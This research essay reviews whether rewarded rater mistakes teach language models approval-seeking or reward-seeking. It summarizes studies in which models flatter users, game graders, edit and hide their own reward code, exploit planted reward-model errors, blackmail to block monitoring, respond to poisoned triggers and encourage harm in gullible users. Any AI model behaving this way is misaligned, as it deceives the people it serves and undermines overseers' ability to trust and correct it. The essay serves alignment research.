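Misfit measures how far the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder that is small under favorable conditions. A student that copies the supervisor perfectly has no misfit and doesn't improve on the supervisor. The inequality usually depends on assumptions, such as the student being able to represent the right answer, so it doesn't mean that every disagreement is an improvement.

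A student does not need to recognize that a training label is wrong to disagree with it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the main explanations for such disagreement: the student can represent more than its supervisor, developers constrain its training more heavily, or they stop training before it has absorbed all the errors. The paper itself examines another factor, the number of labeled examples.

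Two papers from 2025 support the pattern of early progress followed by decline. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun analyzed small image networks and found that, with plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* derives limits on the student's error and also advises against excessive training.

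In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study students whose predictions are a linear function of their labels. In the simplest case, such a student inherits the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, so supervisors' accuracy doesn't determine how much harm their mistakes do. A language model can represent most of the things that mislead human raters, such as a user's stated opinion or a confident tone, so on this account it could readily inherit the resulting errors.

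Li and Cai also prove that comparing supervisors can't reveal the errors they share. They construct two situations in which the supervisors give identical labels, but training on the first supervisor's labels makes the student better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. Without some correct labels, no procedure can reliably tell the two apart, even with unlimited unlabeled data. The proof applies to linear students, and fine-tuning a large language model isn't linear. But a language model also has no way to detect an error common to all its labels without another source of correct information.

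The harm from a supervisor's bias can also depend on the mix of cases in training. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) gives the example of telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. A weak supervisor may partly rely on the background. In the paper's analysis, a student with enough labels always beats its supervisor if animals in unusual places are equally common in the supervisor's training data and the student's. If they aren't, the student can fail to beat it however many labels it gets. Experiments on image benchmarks supported the theory, and retraining the student on its most confident predictions helped considerably. This suggests that a rater bias that does little harm on one mix of prompts could do much more on another.

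A separate problem is that a student can't correct its supervisor's errors if it already shares them. This is a growing problem when AI models do the rating, because models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable, according to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025).

Recent work shows that almost all of the gap can sometimes be closed. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes AI agents that propose and test their own methods for training a strong model with a weak supervisor. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* compares them with two human researchers, who spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset. After five more days, the agents had recovered 97% of it. The models were small, with about 4 billion parameters in the student and half a billion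 in the supervisor.

That shows that models can learn from flawed labels without copying the mistakes. But the agents could submit their ideas to an evaluation server, and scoring progress on this measure requires correct answers, which developers don't have for questions their raters get wrong. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reports that the improvement vanished in production. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students with weak supervisors and models trained on correct labels, and warns that confidently wrong labels can make a student's training fail completely when the data differ from the supervisor's training data.

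### Mistakes that people really make

Weak-to-strong experiments use a model's mistakes in place of human ones, and most research on noisy labels uses correct labels that were flipped artificially. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) explains that researchers often assume errors are random flips because they don't yet understand well how real labeling errors arise. It proposes treating a label as a measurement that depends on the item, the labeler and the circumstances.

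Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, compared artificial mistakes with human ones. They used a collection of tweets in which experts, and later crowd workers, had labeled each word's part of speech. They replaced up to 20% of the expert labels, sometimes with random errors and sometimes with labels that human annotators had chosen, and trained a language model on each version.

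The model's accuracy against the expert labels stayed high when the errors were random, but fell steadily as the share of the more challenging kinds of human error rose. Chong and colleagues explain that human mistakes are related to the text, so a model can learn them. As accuracy against the expert labels fell, the model's score against the corrupted labels appeared to rise, so a developer with only the crowd's labels would have thought the model was improving.

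The crowd's majority vote differed from the experts' tags on 20.46% of the data. If the experts were right, these are the kind of case Wentworth meant, where the most common human answer is wrong. But part-of-speech tagging is a technical skill, and people may be better at judging whether an answer helped them.

Human mistakes were also harder to spot than random errors. A trained model gave randomly wrong labels a low probability, but it often gave human errors at least as high a probability as correct labels. Even so, ranking labels by the probability a large language model gave them found real errors better than earlier methods did, so these probabilities do contain some information about where people go wrong.

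*Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) found further signs of this in judgments about emotion and morality. Researchers showed language models an item with its human label, then asked them to predict the label. The models sometimes gave a different answer, even though they could have copied the label, and these disagreements helped identify and correct mistaken labels. Burns and colleagues' student models were also given labels, but their training rewarded matching them. The contrast suggests that a model may readily contradict a human label until training rewards agreement.

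Some researchers now use language models to generate human-like mistakes. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to mislabel about 25% to 58% of the items in each of its datasets. It cites evidence that these models share some human tendencies, such as overgeneralizing. This is cheaper than collecting real mistakes, but a simulated rater may fail to reproduce the errors that matter most, those specific to people judging an answer addressed to them.

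### Copying a mistake and wanting approval

All of these experiments measure whether a model gives its supervisor's wrong answer, but not why. A model trained on labels that were wrong on the longest questions might have learned a crude rule about length, formed a mistaken idea of the task, or learned to predict what its supervisor would say. Its accuracy would be the same in each case, but only predicting the supervisor is related to approval.

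Turner made the related point that a digit classifier's outputs have no meaning apart from the names people give them. If most labels call a 1 a "7", a classifier that answers "7" has learned its trainers' naming convention and isn't clearly wrong about anything.

Davis took up a distinction that Paul Christiano drew in 2015 between two systems for labeling videos. The first predicts which label a person would choose, while the second understands the scene in roughly the way a person does. They usually agree, but the first system might label a video "apple" if it showed only the words "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple." Davis thought it would be very dangerous to build the first kind of system without realizing it. But he considered the likelihood of doing so an empirical question about training, and thought current language models looked more like the second. Wentworth,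 answering in the voice of Doomimir, said that predicting a person's response to a bribe isn't complicated, and that pretraining on the internet makes such predictions easier. This is a good reason to think a model could learn to predict its raters, but weaker evidence that a few mistaken labels would make it rely on those predictions when it can already identify the correct answer.

Whether a model learns its supervisor's mistakes also depends on the form of training. Weak-to-strong students learn from labels, which supply the wrong answer on every question the supervisor gets wrong. A model in RLHF has to generate the wrong answer itself, so it may never discover some mistakes that a student would copy. But reinforcement learning can also lead a model to search for answers that exploit a rater's weakness, which training only to match labels doesn't encourage.

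The experiment that put the supervisor's verdict in the prompt comes closest to approval-seeking, because the student learned to agree with an opinion it had just read. But the student could do this by repeating one word from a fixed sentence, without tracking whose opinion it was or what that person would reward. An approval-seeking model would also adapt to the rater's preferences when they changed or had to be inferred from the conversation.

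## Does a rewarded mistake teach approval-seeking or something narrower?

A mistaken rating makes a falsehood more likely, but several different changes in the model could have that effect. After a rater rewards the false answer about antibiotics, the model might have learned any of these lessons:

- Antibiotics shorten the flu.
- Endorse what users plan to do about their health.
- Agree with users, whatever the subject.
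- Say what raters like.
- Give the answer that will earn the highest reward.

Suppose the developers now replace their raters with experts who want the truth, make sure the reward follows the experts' judgments, and tell the model about both changes. The table shows how a model would answer if it had learned only one of the lessons and was otherwise honest and well informed.

| Lesson learned | User with flu plans to ask for antibiotics | User misstates a tax rule | User asks whether antibiotics help with flu |
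|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics shorten the flu | Falsehood | Truth | Falsehood |
| Endorse health plans | Falsehood | Truth | Truth |
| Agree with users | Falsehood | Falsehood | Truth |
| Say what raters like | Truth | Truth | Truth |
| Earn the highest reward | Truth | Truth | Truth |

An approval-seeking model passes all three tests, while a model that has learned a false fact fails two of them. Tests with raters who are known to want the truth therefore can't reveal approval-seeking. To detect it, developers would have to tell the model that raters like a particular wrong answer, ideally one that training had never rewarded. An approval-seeking model would start giving that answer, and a model with a narrow habit would carry on as before. Distinguishing approval-seeking from reward-seeking would again require a scorer that overrules the raters.

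### Strengthening what was already there

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* supports the narrower answer. Turner objected to the common assumption that reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward. He argued that reward is a signal that changes the network, and that its effect is to "reinforce computations which lead to it". He quotes that line again in the discussion of *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a 2025 coding experiment. If the model wrote the antibiotics falsehood out of a habit of sounding supportive, the update strengthens that habit. The update can't strengthen a prediction about the rater if the model never made one.

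Turner also argues that a model selected for scoring well doesn't necessarily try to score well. He compares this with evolution, which selected human genes for something close to leaving descendants, yet people don't try to have as many children as possible. The comparison weakens the argument about rater errors, since many habits besides approval-seeking can accompany high ratings, but it doesn't show which habits training will favor.

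The argument fits a robot that learns from scratch better than it fits a language model. Before anyone rates its answers, a language model has processed a lot of text about reward, graders and flattering assistants. It may already be able to predict a rater's reaction, and a rewarded falsehood can then strengthen the link between that prediction and the answer. Turner has since accepted this point and considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training won't by itself produce a model that would reliably rather get the reward without finishing the task than finish the task without the reward. A model could fall well short of that demanding standard and still tell raters what they like to hear.

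One commenter on the coding experiment questioned how literally to take Turner's claim that updates strengthen the computation behind an answer. If a model writes out reasoning and then a rewarded answer, the update clearly makes that written reasoning more likely. But inside the network, the update makes whatever change most easily raises the probability of those words, which may not strengthen the computation that produced them. A model that first stated a falsehood by mistake could in principle learn to repeat it to win approval, or the reverse. The commenter still thought the claim was probably true to a large extent.

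Paul Christiano distinguishes two policies that a model might learn from human feedback: an intended policy of answering honestly and as well as it can, and an instrumental policy of predicting what a person would say and then saying that, even where it knows better. He earlier drew a similar contrast between a system that understands a video and one that predicts how people would label it. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he writes that many optimists expect to find a way to make capable models report their beliefs honestly. He has traditionally avoided the simple training strategy, largely because he is "scared that it will learn the instrumental policy". But he disagrees with researchers who have already given up on it, and wants to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem is hard.

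A model might state a falsehood that raters reward because it seeks their approval, or because it reasons as people do and makes the same mistakes. Some people believe that antibiotics work against flu, and a model trained on their writing can repeat that belief without predicting how anyone will react. Rewarding the answer could strengthen the mistake directly. The model would then give worse medical advice, but it wouldn't be looking for what raters want to hear.

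Mallen has suggested that training may instead change what a model believes about its developers. His example is a model that loses reward for not hard-coding the answer to a faulty test. Training might make the model want to hard-code such answers, or it might leave the model's motivation unchanged and convince it that the developers wanted hard-coding. Developers could tell the difference by persuading the model that they don't want hard-coded answers, since a model that had only misunderstood them should stop. In the antibiotics case, the model might have concluded that its developers value reassurance over correction.

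If this misunderstanding spread far enough, it would be hard to distinguish from reward-seeking. Redwood Research's essay on fitness-seekers describes a model that still sees itself as a helpful assistant but has come to think users want whatever gets rewarded. It would behave mostly like a reward-seeker, though it might improve if someone convinced it users wanted something else.

### A motive that pays in many settings

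The case that rewarded mistakes teach approval-seeking depends on how rewards add up over many episodes. In the earlier example of 1,000 episodes, an honest model earned 950 points and a competent approval-seeker earned 1,000. Suppose users state a mistaken belief in 200 of those episodes. Raters prefer a correction in 150 of them and agreement in the other 50, which involve ten common misconceptions with five episodes each.

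A model that always agrees with users gains 50 points over the honest model but loses 150, ending with 850. Accurate ratings will therefore tend to train that habit away. A model that has adopted one of the ten misconceptions as fact earns 955, and it would have to adopt all ten to match the approval-seeker's 1,000.

Approval-seeking can also gain strength from all 50 mistakes, while each false belief gains from only five. Redwood Research argues that training may favor widely applicable patterns because it reinforces them in more circumstances. Mallen compares this to pretraining, in which models learn general patterns that help with many texts instead of memorizing each one. The advantage depends on how many settings contain mistakes. It also depends on the model already using predictions about its raters in at least some of those settings, because otherwise training has no such tendency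 to reinforce.

The two arguments are compatible. Turner's is about what a single update strengthens, and the broad argument is about which of those effects remain after thousands more. A rewarded mistake might at first teach the model several lessons, and accurate ratings would then remove the ones that fail elsewhere. Whether this happens in practice depends on how language models generalize. Researchers have studied that mostly with flaws they planted and with faulty automatic tests, and none of the main experiments relied on ordinary mistakes by human raters.

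### From flattery to tampering

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early test of whether rewarded flattery would spread to worse behavior. Researchers put a model through a series of tasks that each offered a way to cheat. The first tasks rewarded it for matching the user's political views. Later ones involved worse conduct, such as altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. At the end, the model got access to a version of its own code, including the part that computed its reward.

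The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, although the researchers had never trained it to do so. In seven of those trials, it also hid the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to tamper with its reward in 100,000 trials.

The model had evidently learned something broader than agreeing about politics. Training the sycophancy away substantially reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it, which suggests the two behaviors had some common cause. Adding the kind of training companies use to make chatbots helpful, honest and harmless made no significant difference.

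Anthropic did not claim that the production models of the time would do the same in realistic conditions. The researchers had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, explained to the model that it was in training, and given it a private scratchpad for its plans. The tampering also came after the whole series of tasks, so we can't tell from the rate what rewarding flattery alone would have taught the model. And editing one's own reward is an odd way to seek approval, since raters wouldn't like it. The experiment is better evidence that a model can acquire a rare but general willingness to cheat, or some degree of reward-seeking.

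### Errors that a model had read about

Other researchers at Anthropic later set out to build a model that does whatever it believes will score well. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues first invented 52 errors that reward models might make. Two of these were giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and giving lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The team then trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic articles, memos and research papers describing all 52 errors.

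They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning on a reward signal that contained those 47. The examples gave no opportunity to exploit the other five, and the reward signal neither rewarded nor penalized exploiting them.

Reading synthetic documents about the errors barely changed how often the model exploited them. After the team trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, it also exploited the other five much more often. This is Wentworth's distinction between having a concept of the rating process and aiming at it. The documents gave the model the concept, and rewarding it for exploiting some of the errors taught it to act on that concept.

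The model also responded to errors that were first described to it in a prompt. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks, even where the code serves no purpose. When asked a question about solar panels, based on a different article, the model included an unnecessary code block in its answer. To check whether it would follow any preference described in an article, Marks and colleagues also used articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians and academic reviewers. After learning to exploit the 47 errors, the model followed the supposed preferences of reward models more often than those of the other groups. Before that training, it had followed both almost equally often.

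A model with 47 separate habits would not have done this, so the result shows that rewarded mistakes can teach a general aim. In this report's terms, the aim is closer to reward-seeking than to approval-seeking, because the model acted on its beliefs about an automatic scorer and knew that users wouldn't want some of the results.

The general aim depended heavily on the synthetic documents the model was trained on. When the team left them out and kept the rest of the training, the model showed much less of this behavior. The documents gave a single explanation for quirks that would otherwise be unrelated, such as chocolate in recipes and unidiomatic variable names. A language model may already have such an explanation for human raters' mistakes, because it has been trained on many descriptions of people who enjoy flattery and dislike correction.

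But the errors in this training were not occasional. The example answers exploited the 47 errors at every opportunity, and each error was simple enough to state in a sentence. Part of the training also taught the model to conceal its aim. The team then asked four groups of researchers to work out what was wrong with the model. The three groups with access to its weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, identified less than 15% of the strange behaviors in more than 70 hours of combined work and didn't find their cause. It couldn't rule out that someone had trained the model directly on each behavior, which is the same difficulty as telling a broad lesson from many narrow ones.

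### What cheating on a test teaches

Late in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of programming tasks, known as reward hacking, went on to reason about harmful goals and to sabotage safety research. The flaws were in automatic graders, so no rater had made a mistake.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The model was given 103 programming problems whose tests contained wrong answers. It could pass by ending the program before any test ran, or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Its prompt contained hints about these tricks. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end.

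The team then measured misconduct in situations unrelated to programming tests. In one, the model worked as a trading assistant and could get its own role expanded by framing a human colleague for a regulatory violation. In another, it could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a monitoring system. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat, but it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to.

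This is a broad lesson, but it doesn't look like approval-seeking, because blackmail would not please a rater and nothing in training had rewarded it. Jose and Stastny attribute the spread to an existing association between reward hacking and misalignment. On their account, rewarding one kind of misconduct makes the model more like an AI that would commit other kinds. A rewarded falsehood could work the same way if the model already associates flattery with dishonesty. The model might then become less honest in general without paying more attention to its raters.

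Inoculation prompting can change this lesson without changing which behavior is rewarded. During training, developers add a prompt that permits the bad behavior. One prompt in this experiment told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behavior in this case, so cheating became a way to follow instructions. The resulting models still cheated, but they scored about as well on the misconduct tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

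MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that inoculation was the most reliable remedy they tried. But in another replication, Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit on the models they tested. Where inoculation does work, it counts against any simple rule about what a rewarded mistake teaches, because the same behavior and reward led to general misconduct under one prompt and to little more than cheating under another.

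Jose and Stastny also tried to change in advance what the model would learn from being rewarded for cheating. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, defended this view when challenged, and judged its own cheating more favorably. When they then rewarded it for cheating, it became more misaligned than models that hadn't seen the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

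Synthetic documents did work when they created a new association instead of opposing an old one. The team trained a model on documents linking reward hacking with particular ethical stances, and the model adopted those stances when it was then rewarded for hacking. This supports the view that rewarding an act strengthens whatever the model associates with it. It also means that asking a model for its opinion of flattery won't show developers what the model will learn from being rewarded for flattery.

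### Broad lessons tied to narrow cues

A model can learn many kinds of misconduct but show them only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model seemed normal when they asked it general questions, such as how to make money quickly. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when they asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The model had generalized from poisoned food to bad advice on other subjects, but only when the prompt involved fish or the sea.

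They also found that inoculation can leave misconduct behind in a similar way. Models trained with a permissive prompt behaved well on ordinary questions, but prompts that resembled the permissive one could bring the misconduct back, even if they meant the opposite. The problem shrank but didn't disappear when the model learned from its own answers or when the training examples included reasoning. Real reinforcement learning usually has both features, so the problem may be milder there.

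These experiments trained models to imitate example answers, with no raters or rewards. If rewarded mistakes work similarly, a model might learn from flattered Chatbot Arena voters to be dishonest in several ways, but only in conversations that resemble theirs. That lesson would be narrow in when it applies and broad in what it affects, so it doesn't fit the table at the start of this section, which treats each lesson as one or the other. A standard honesty test could miss the dishonesty completely if its prompts don't resemble those conversations.

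### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The argument about rater errors assumes that mistaken rewards cause the harm. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* tested whether a model could learn to cheat from correct answers alone. Ariana Azarbal, who ran the experiment, gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. She used a system prompt to urge the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for the incorrect ones, and 28% of its solutions contained such special cases.

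Azarbal and a colleague kept only honest solutions, 146 in total, and trained the model on them without the prompt that had encouraged cheating. The model then cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the prompt during training, cheating fell, as one would expect from training on honest solutions.

The solutions were honest, but the model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning passages that preceded them, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one passage, it considered building a workaround for the incorrect tests but then wrote the correct function. Training on such passages made the model more likely to consider workarounds when nobody had suggested them.

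GPT-4o also cheated more after training on these solutions, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with, cheated less. All the models still cheated more than they did when the encouraging prompt stayed in place during training. A reader's suggested explanation for the difference between models is that a model that rarely thinks about cheating mainly learns to consider it, while one that already considers it mostly learns to decide against it.

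Turner, who had suggested the research direction, took the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations behind an answer. Other commenters replied that people had worried for years about models that score well for the wrong reasons. The mechanism is also somewhat uncertain because the experiment didn't include a run on the code alone, without the reasoning, which would have shown directly whether the reasoning was responsible. The team doubts that this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today.

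A model might correctly tell a user that antibiotics won't help, after reasoning that the rater is probably a doctor and will want a correction. The rating is accurate, but the update also reinforces working out what the rater wants. Approval-seeking could therefore grow even if every rating were correct. Rating mistakes would still matter, because an approval-seeker has an advantage over an honest model only when raters make them.

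Azarbal and colleagues also use the effect in the opposite direction, in a method they call recontextualization. They generate answers with a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then reinforce those answers as if they came from a more permissive prompt. The model learns to behave well even when the prompt permits misbehavior. Like inoculation, the method relies on the difference between what the prompt permits and what the model does.

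### When models reason about reward

Developers can sometimes look for approval-seeking or reward-seeking in what a model writes before it answers. Redwood Research reports signs of variants of reward-seeking in some current models, although it expects real models to have mixed motives. A model that writes about its grader during training has at least connected its task with how someone will score it. When Cotra described Alex, this was only a forecast.

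Turner cautions that such remarks are ambiguous. When a model writes that an action will bring a higher reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing the task well, or imitating text in which AI systems talk about reward. It may instead want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. His 2022 essay argued against only the last of these, but any of the four could make a model more responsive to raters' mistakes if the habit of thinking about reward guides its answers.

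Better evidence comes from changing which behavior is rewarded and seeing what the model does. Mallen suggests offering a model high reward for harmful or unproductive behavior and checking whether it goes along. A commenter who wanted someone to build such a test guessed that two existing models would do whatever is rewarded much more readily than others. One was a version from late in reinforcement learning that featured in work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, on training models not to scheme. The other was Anthropic's model that had become misaligned through reward hacking. The guess was untested, but if it is right, extensive training on flawed rewards can teach a model to respond to reward in general.

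Redwood Research describes a version of Mallen's test called an honest test. Developers offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated environment and tell it truthfully what is happening. A model that cares only about its current reward should take the offer, even if it expects the developers to retrain it for accepting. A model that wants to remain in use would refuse, and so would one with the intended values. The method depends on the model believing the offer. If developers train against models that accept, they may teach later models to distrust such offers without making them care less about reward.

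## How many rewarded mistakes does it take?

Ordinary rating mistakes are much rarer than the flaws that researchers have planted in rewards, so the argument about rater errors also depends on how few of them would be enough. The percentage of wrong ratings doesn't settle this by itself, because at least five quantities matter:

- The share of training episodes that are exploitable, such as 5%.
- The number of exploitable episodes. 5% of 1,000 episodes is 50, but 5% of a million is 50,000.
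- The extra reward that approval-seeking earns in each one. A pleasing falsehood might turn a fail into a pass, or it might only raise a score from 7 to 8.
- The variety of settings in which exploitable episodes occur. Fifty mistakes about flu could teach a false belief about flu, while fifty mistakes on different subjects may have little in common except the raters.
- How often the model already seeks approval. Training can't reward a motive that never produces an answer.

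### How fast approval-seeking could spread

A toy model shows how some of these quantities interact. Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that come from approval-seeking, and suppose the rest come from the intended values. Let *q* now stand for the share of episodes that are exploitable, *b* for the extra reward approval-seeking earns in each of them, and *c* for its average cost per episode. It might cost reward because raters catch some lies, because predicting raters takes extra reasoning that developers penalize, or because developers penalize drift from the pretrained model. The simplest equation for its growth is

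$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(qb - c).$$

Biologists use the same equation to describe how a gene variant spreads through a population. Approval-seeking grows if *q* is above *c*/*b* and shrinks if *q* is below it. In the table, approval-seeking initially produces one answer in 10,000, and *b* is 1.

| Exploitable share *q* | Cost *c* | Time until approval-seeking produces half of answers |
|---|---|---|
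| 0.05 | 0 | 184 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 230 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 1,842 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | Never, because its share falls |

If approval-seeking never loses reward, making exploitable episodes ten times rarer slows its spread tenfold but doesn't stop it. The earlier comparison of 1,000 points with 999 included no such loss, so a single exploitable episode put approval-seeking ahead. If approval-seeking loses an average of 0.01 points per episode, it spreads only when more than 1% of episodes are exploitable, and below that threshold more training makes it rarer. An approval-seeker can easily lose this much, since it only has to tell a pleasing falsehood to a rater who knows better in about one episode in 100.

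In the antibiotics example, the rater's preference for the falsehood over the correction moved the log-odds between them by 0.1. At that rate, the equation suggests that about 92 rewarded mistakes would raise approval-seeking from 0.01% of answers to half, however many uneventful episodes came in between. But the model has to produce those mistakes first. If it writes two answers to each prompt, the rater will initially choose between a pleasing falsehood and an honest answer in only about one exploitable episode in 5,000.

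A plain policy gradient that adjusts a single parameter, the log-odds of approval-seeking, takes this into account:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2(qb - c).$$

The extra factor of *p*(1 − *p*) appears because the model seldom samples a rare behavior, so training can seldom reward it. The next table compares the two equations for an exploitable share of 5% and no cost.

| Starting share of approval-seeking | Time to reach half, first equation | Time to reach half, plain policy gradient |
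|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 184 | About 200,000 |
| 1% | 92 | About 2,200 |
| 10% | 44 | About 270 |

With two answers per prompt and the same step size, accumulating the 92 rewarded mistakes would take about 50,000 exploitable episodes, or a million episodes in all.

Some training methods behave more like the first equation. In one such method, developers keep only the answers that pass and retrain the model on them. If honest answers pass 95% of the time and approval-seeking answers always pass, the odds of approval-seeking rise by about 5% per round, however rare it is. GRPO should reinforce approval-seeking faster than the plain policy gradient does, because dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success a larger update.

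The starting share therefore matters a great deal under one rule and fairly little under the other. It may also be the hardest of the five quantities to measure, because flattery can have other causes.

### A fixed number of bad examples

In the first equation, if approval-seeking carries no penalty, the result depends on the number of rewarded mistakes, regardless of how much clean training surrounds them. Experiments on data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into a model's training data, have had similar results.

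In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by random text, to train the models to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked on every model with 250, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

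The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage of training. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, and raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These results are a good reason not to dismiss a small error rate just because it is small. But the attacks are only loosely comparable to rater mistakes. An attacker can choose a trigger that almost never appears in clean data, so the model learns almost nothing from ordinary training about how to respond to it. The cues that accompany rater mistakes, such as a user's false belief, also appear in many episodes where accurate ratings discourage agreement.

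The poisoned documents also supplied the bad output, which ratings don't do. All 250 documents taught the same simple response, while rater mistakes on many subjects would have to teach the model a motive, to seek approval. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more examples.

In another experiment, the team taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Continued training on clean text alone gradually made the switching less reliable. They also found that a model needed more poisoned examples when many of them arrived in the same batch, and they suspect that the number of separate updates matters. If that also holds for ratings, mistakes spread throughout training would reinforce approval-seeking more than the same number in a single batch.

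### Targeting 2% of users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that comes closer to the argument about raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users, played by another copy of the same model. In each round they sampled conversations, then used the highest-rated sixteenth as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

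In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling, smoking or anger. Most gave higher ratings for sound advice, but 2% were "gameable" and preferred encouragement to do the harmful thing they were considering. The chatbot could see a short profile of each user, which described the gameable users as gullible and the others as independent.

The model learned to encourage harm when talking to the 2% and behaved appropriately with everyone else. The team illustrated this with two profiles of a restaurant owner who had been shouting at his staff and wife. In one, he was willing to explore the causes of his anger, and the model offered to help him do so. In the other, he believed the chatbot was infallible, and the model told him to yell more often and with more passion.

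When 2% of users were gameable, those users' average rating rose from 4.3 to 6.5 out of 10. It reached 8.6 in a run where every user was gameable, so the 2% share produced about half of that gain. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the model trained with 2% gameable users and the original.

A 2% share was enough here partly because the gameable users consistently rewarded bad advice, the difference in their ratings was large, and the profile made them easy to identify. Compared with the original model, the model from the run with only gameable users scored 4.3 points higher with gameable users but 5.4 points lower with independent ones. Bad advice therefore raises the expected rating only if the user has at least a 55% chance of being gameable. When only 2% of users are gameable, a cue has to be about 60 times as common among them as among the rest to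 raise the probability that high. The profiles provided such a cue, but few things that real users write would be so informative.

Williams and colleagues also tried weaker cues, but with half of the users gameable. In the hardest versions, the opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, and the model had to work out the user's type during the conversation. It gave harmful answers to 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others. They expect these rates to depend on the share of gameable users, since a model that can't tell the two types apart has less incentive to risk harmful answers when gameable users are rare.

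It isn't clear that the model learned to seek approval in general. In another version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to give bad advice faster than it had with profiles that described gullibility. The model may simply have learned a habit tied to whatever cue predicted the ratings.

The team also tested whether the learned behavior carried over to other tasks. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored almost the same as the original model when it handled bookings, advised people on risky choices or discussed politics with partisan users. The model trained only on gameable therapy users improved from 6.8 to 9.6 with the partisan users, whose ratings depended on whether it agreed with them. Training with a larger share of gameable users thus seems to have changed the model's behavior more broadly, although these other tasks didn't include the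 user profiles that the 2% model had learned to use.

The experiment applies less directly to paid raters than to users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only the mistakes that most annotators would make. In that case, it couldn't exploit a 2% minority with unusual tastes. The users were also simulated, and the team says that the simulated feedback isn't representative of real users in every setting but is plausible for some minorities of users.

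### More varied training

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, puts into equations the idea that a general motive can gain from more settings than a narrow habit. Its subject is reward-seeking, which it loosely defines as habitually reasoning about wanting reward and then acting on that reasoning. It treats training as a collection of environments, each a type of task with its own grading. In each environment, an answer comes either from reward-seeking or from a "local skill", a habit that works there without any thought of reward. The model's average reward in an environment is

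$$R = p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_L,$$

where *p* is now the share of answers that come from reward-seeking, *s*ᴿ is their average reward, and *s*ᴸ is the average reward of the others.

The outcome depends on three further properties. The skill gap, *s*ᴿ − *s*ᴸ, is positive if reasoning about reward helps. Learnability is how quickly practice improves each skill. Transfer is how much practice in one environment changes the model's skills, or its tendency to reason about reward, in another.

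In a single environment, reward-seeking can win in two ways. It can start with a positive skill gap and spread before the local skill catches up, or it can start with no advantage and improve fast enough to pull ahead. Both skills can eventually reach a perfect score, so if the local skill improves fast enough, reward-seeking loses its advantage before it becomes common.

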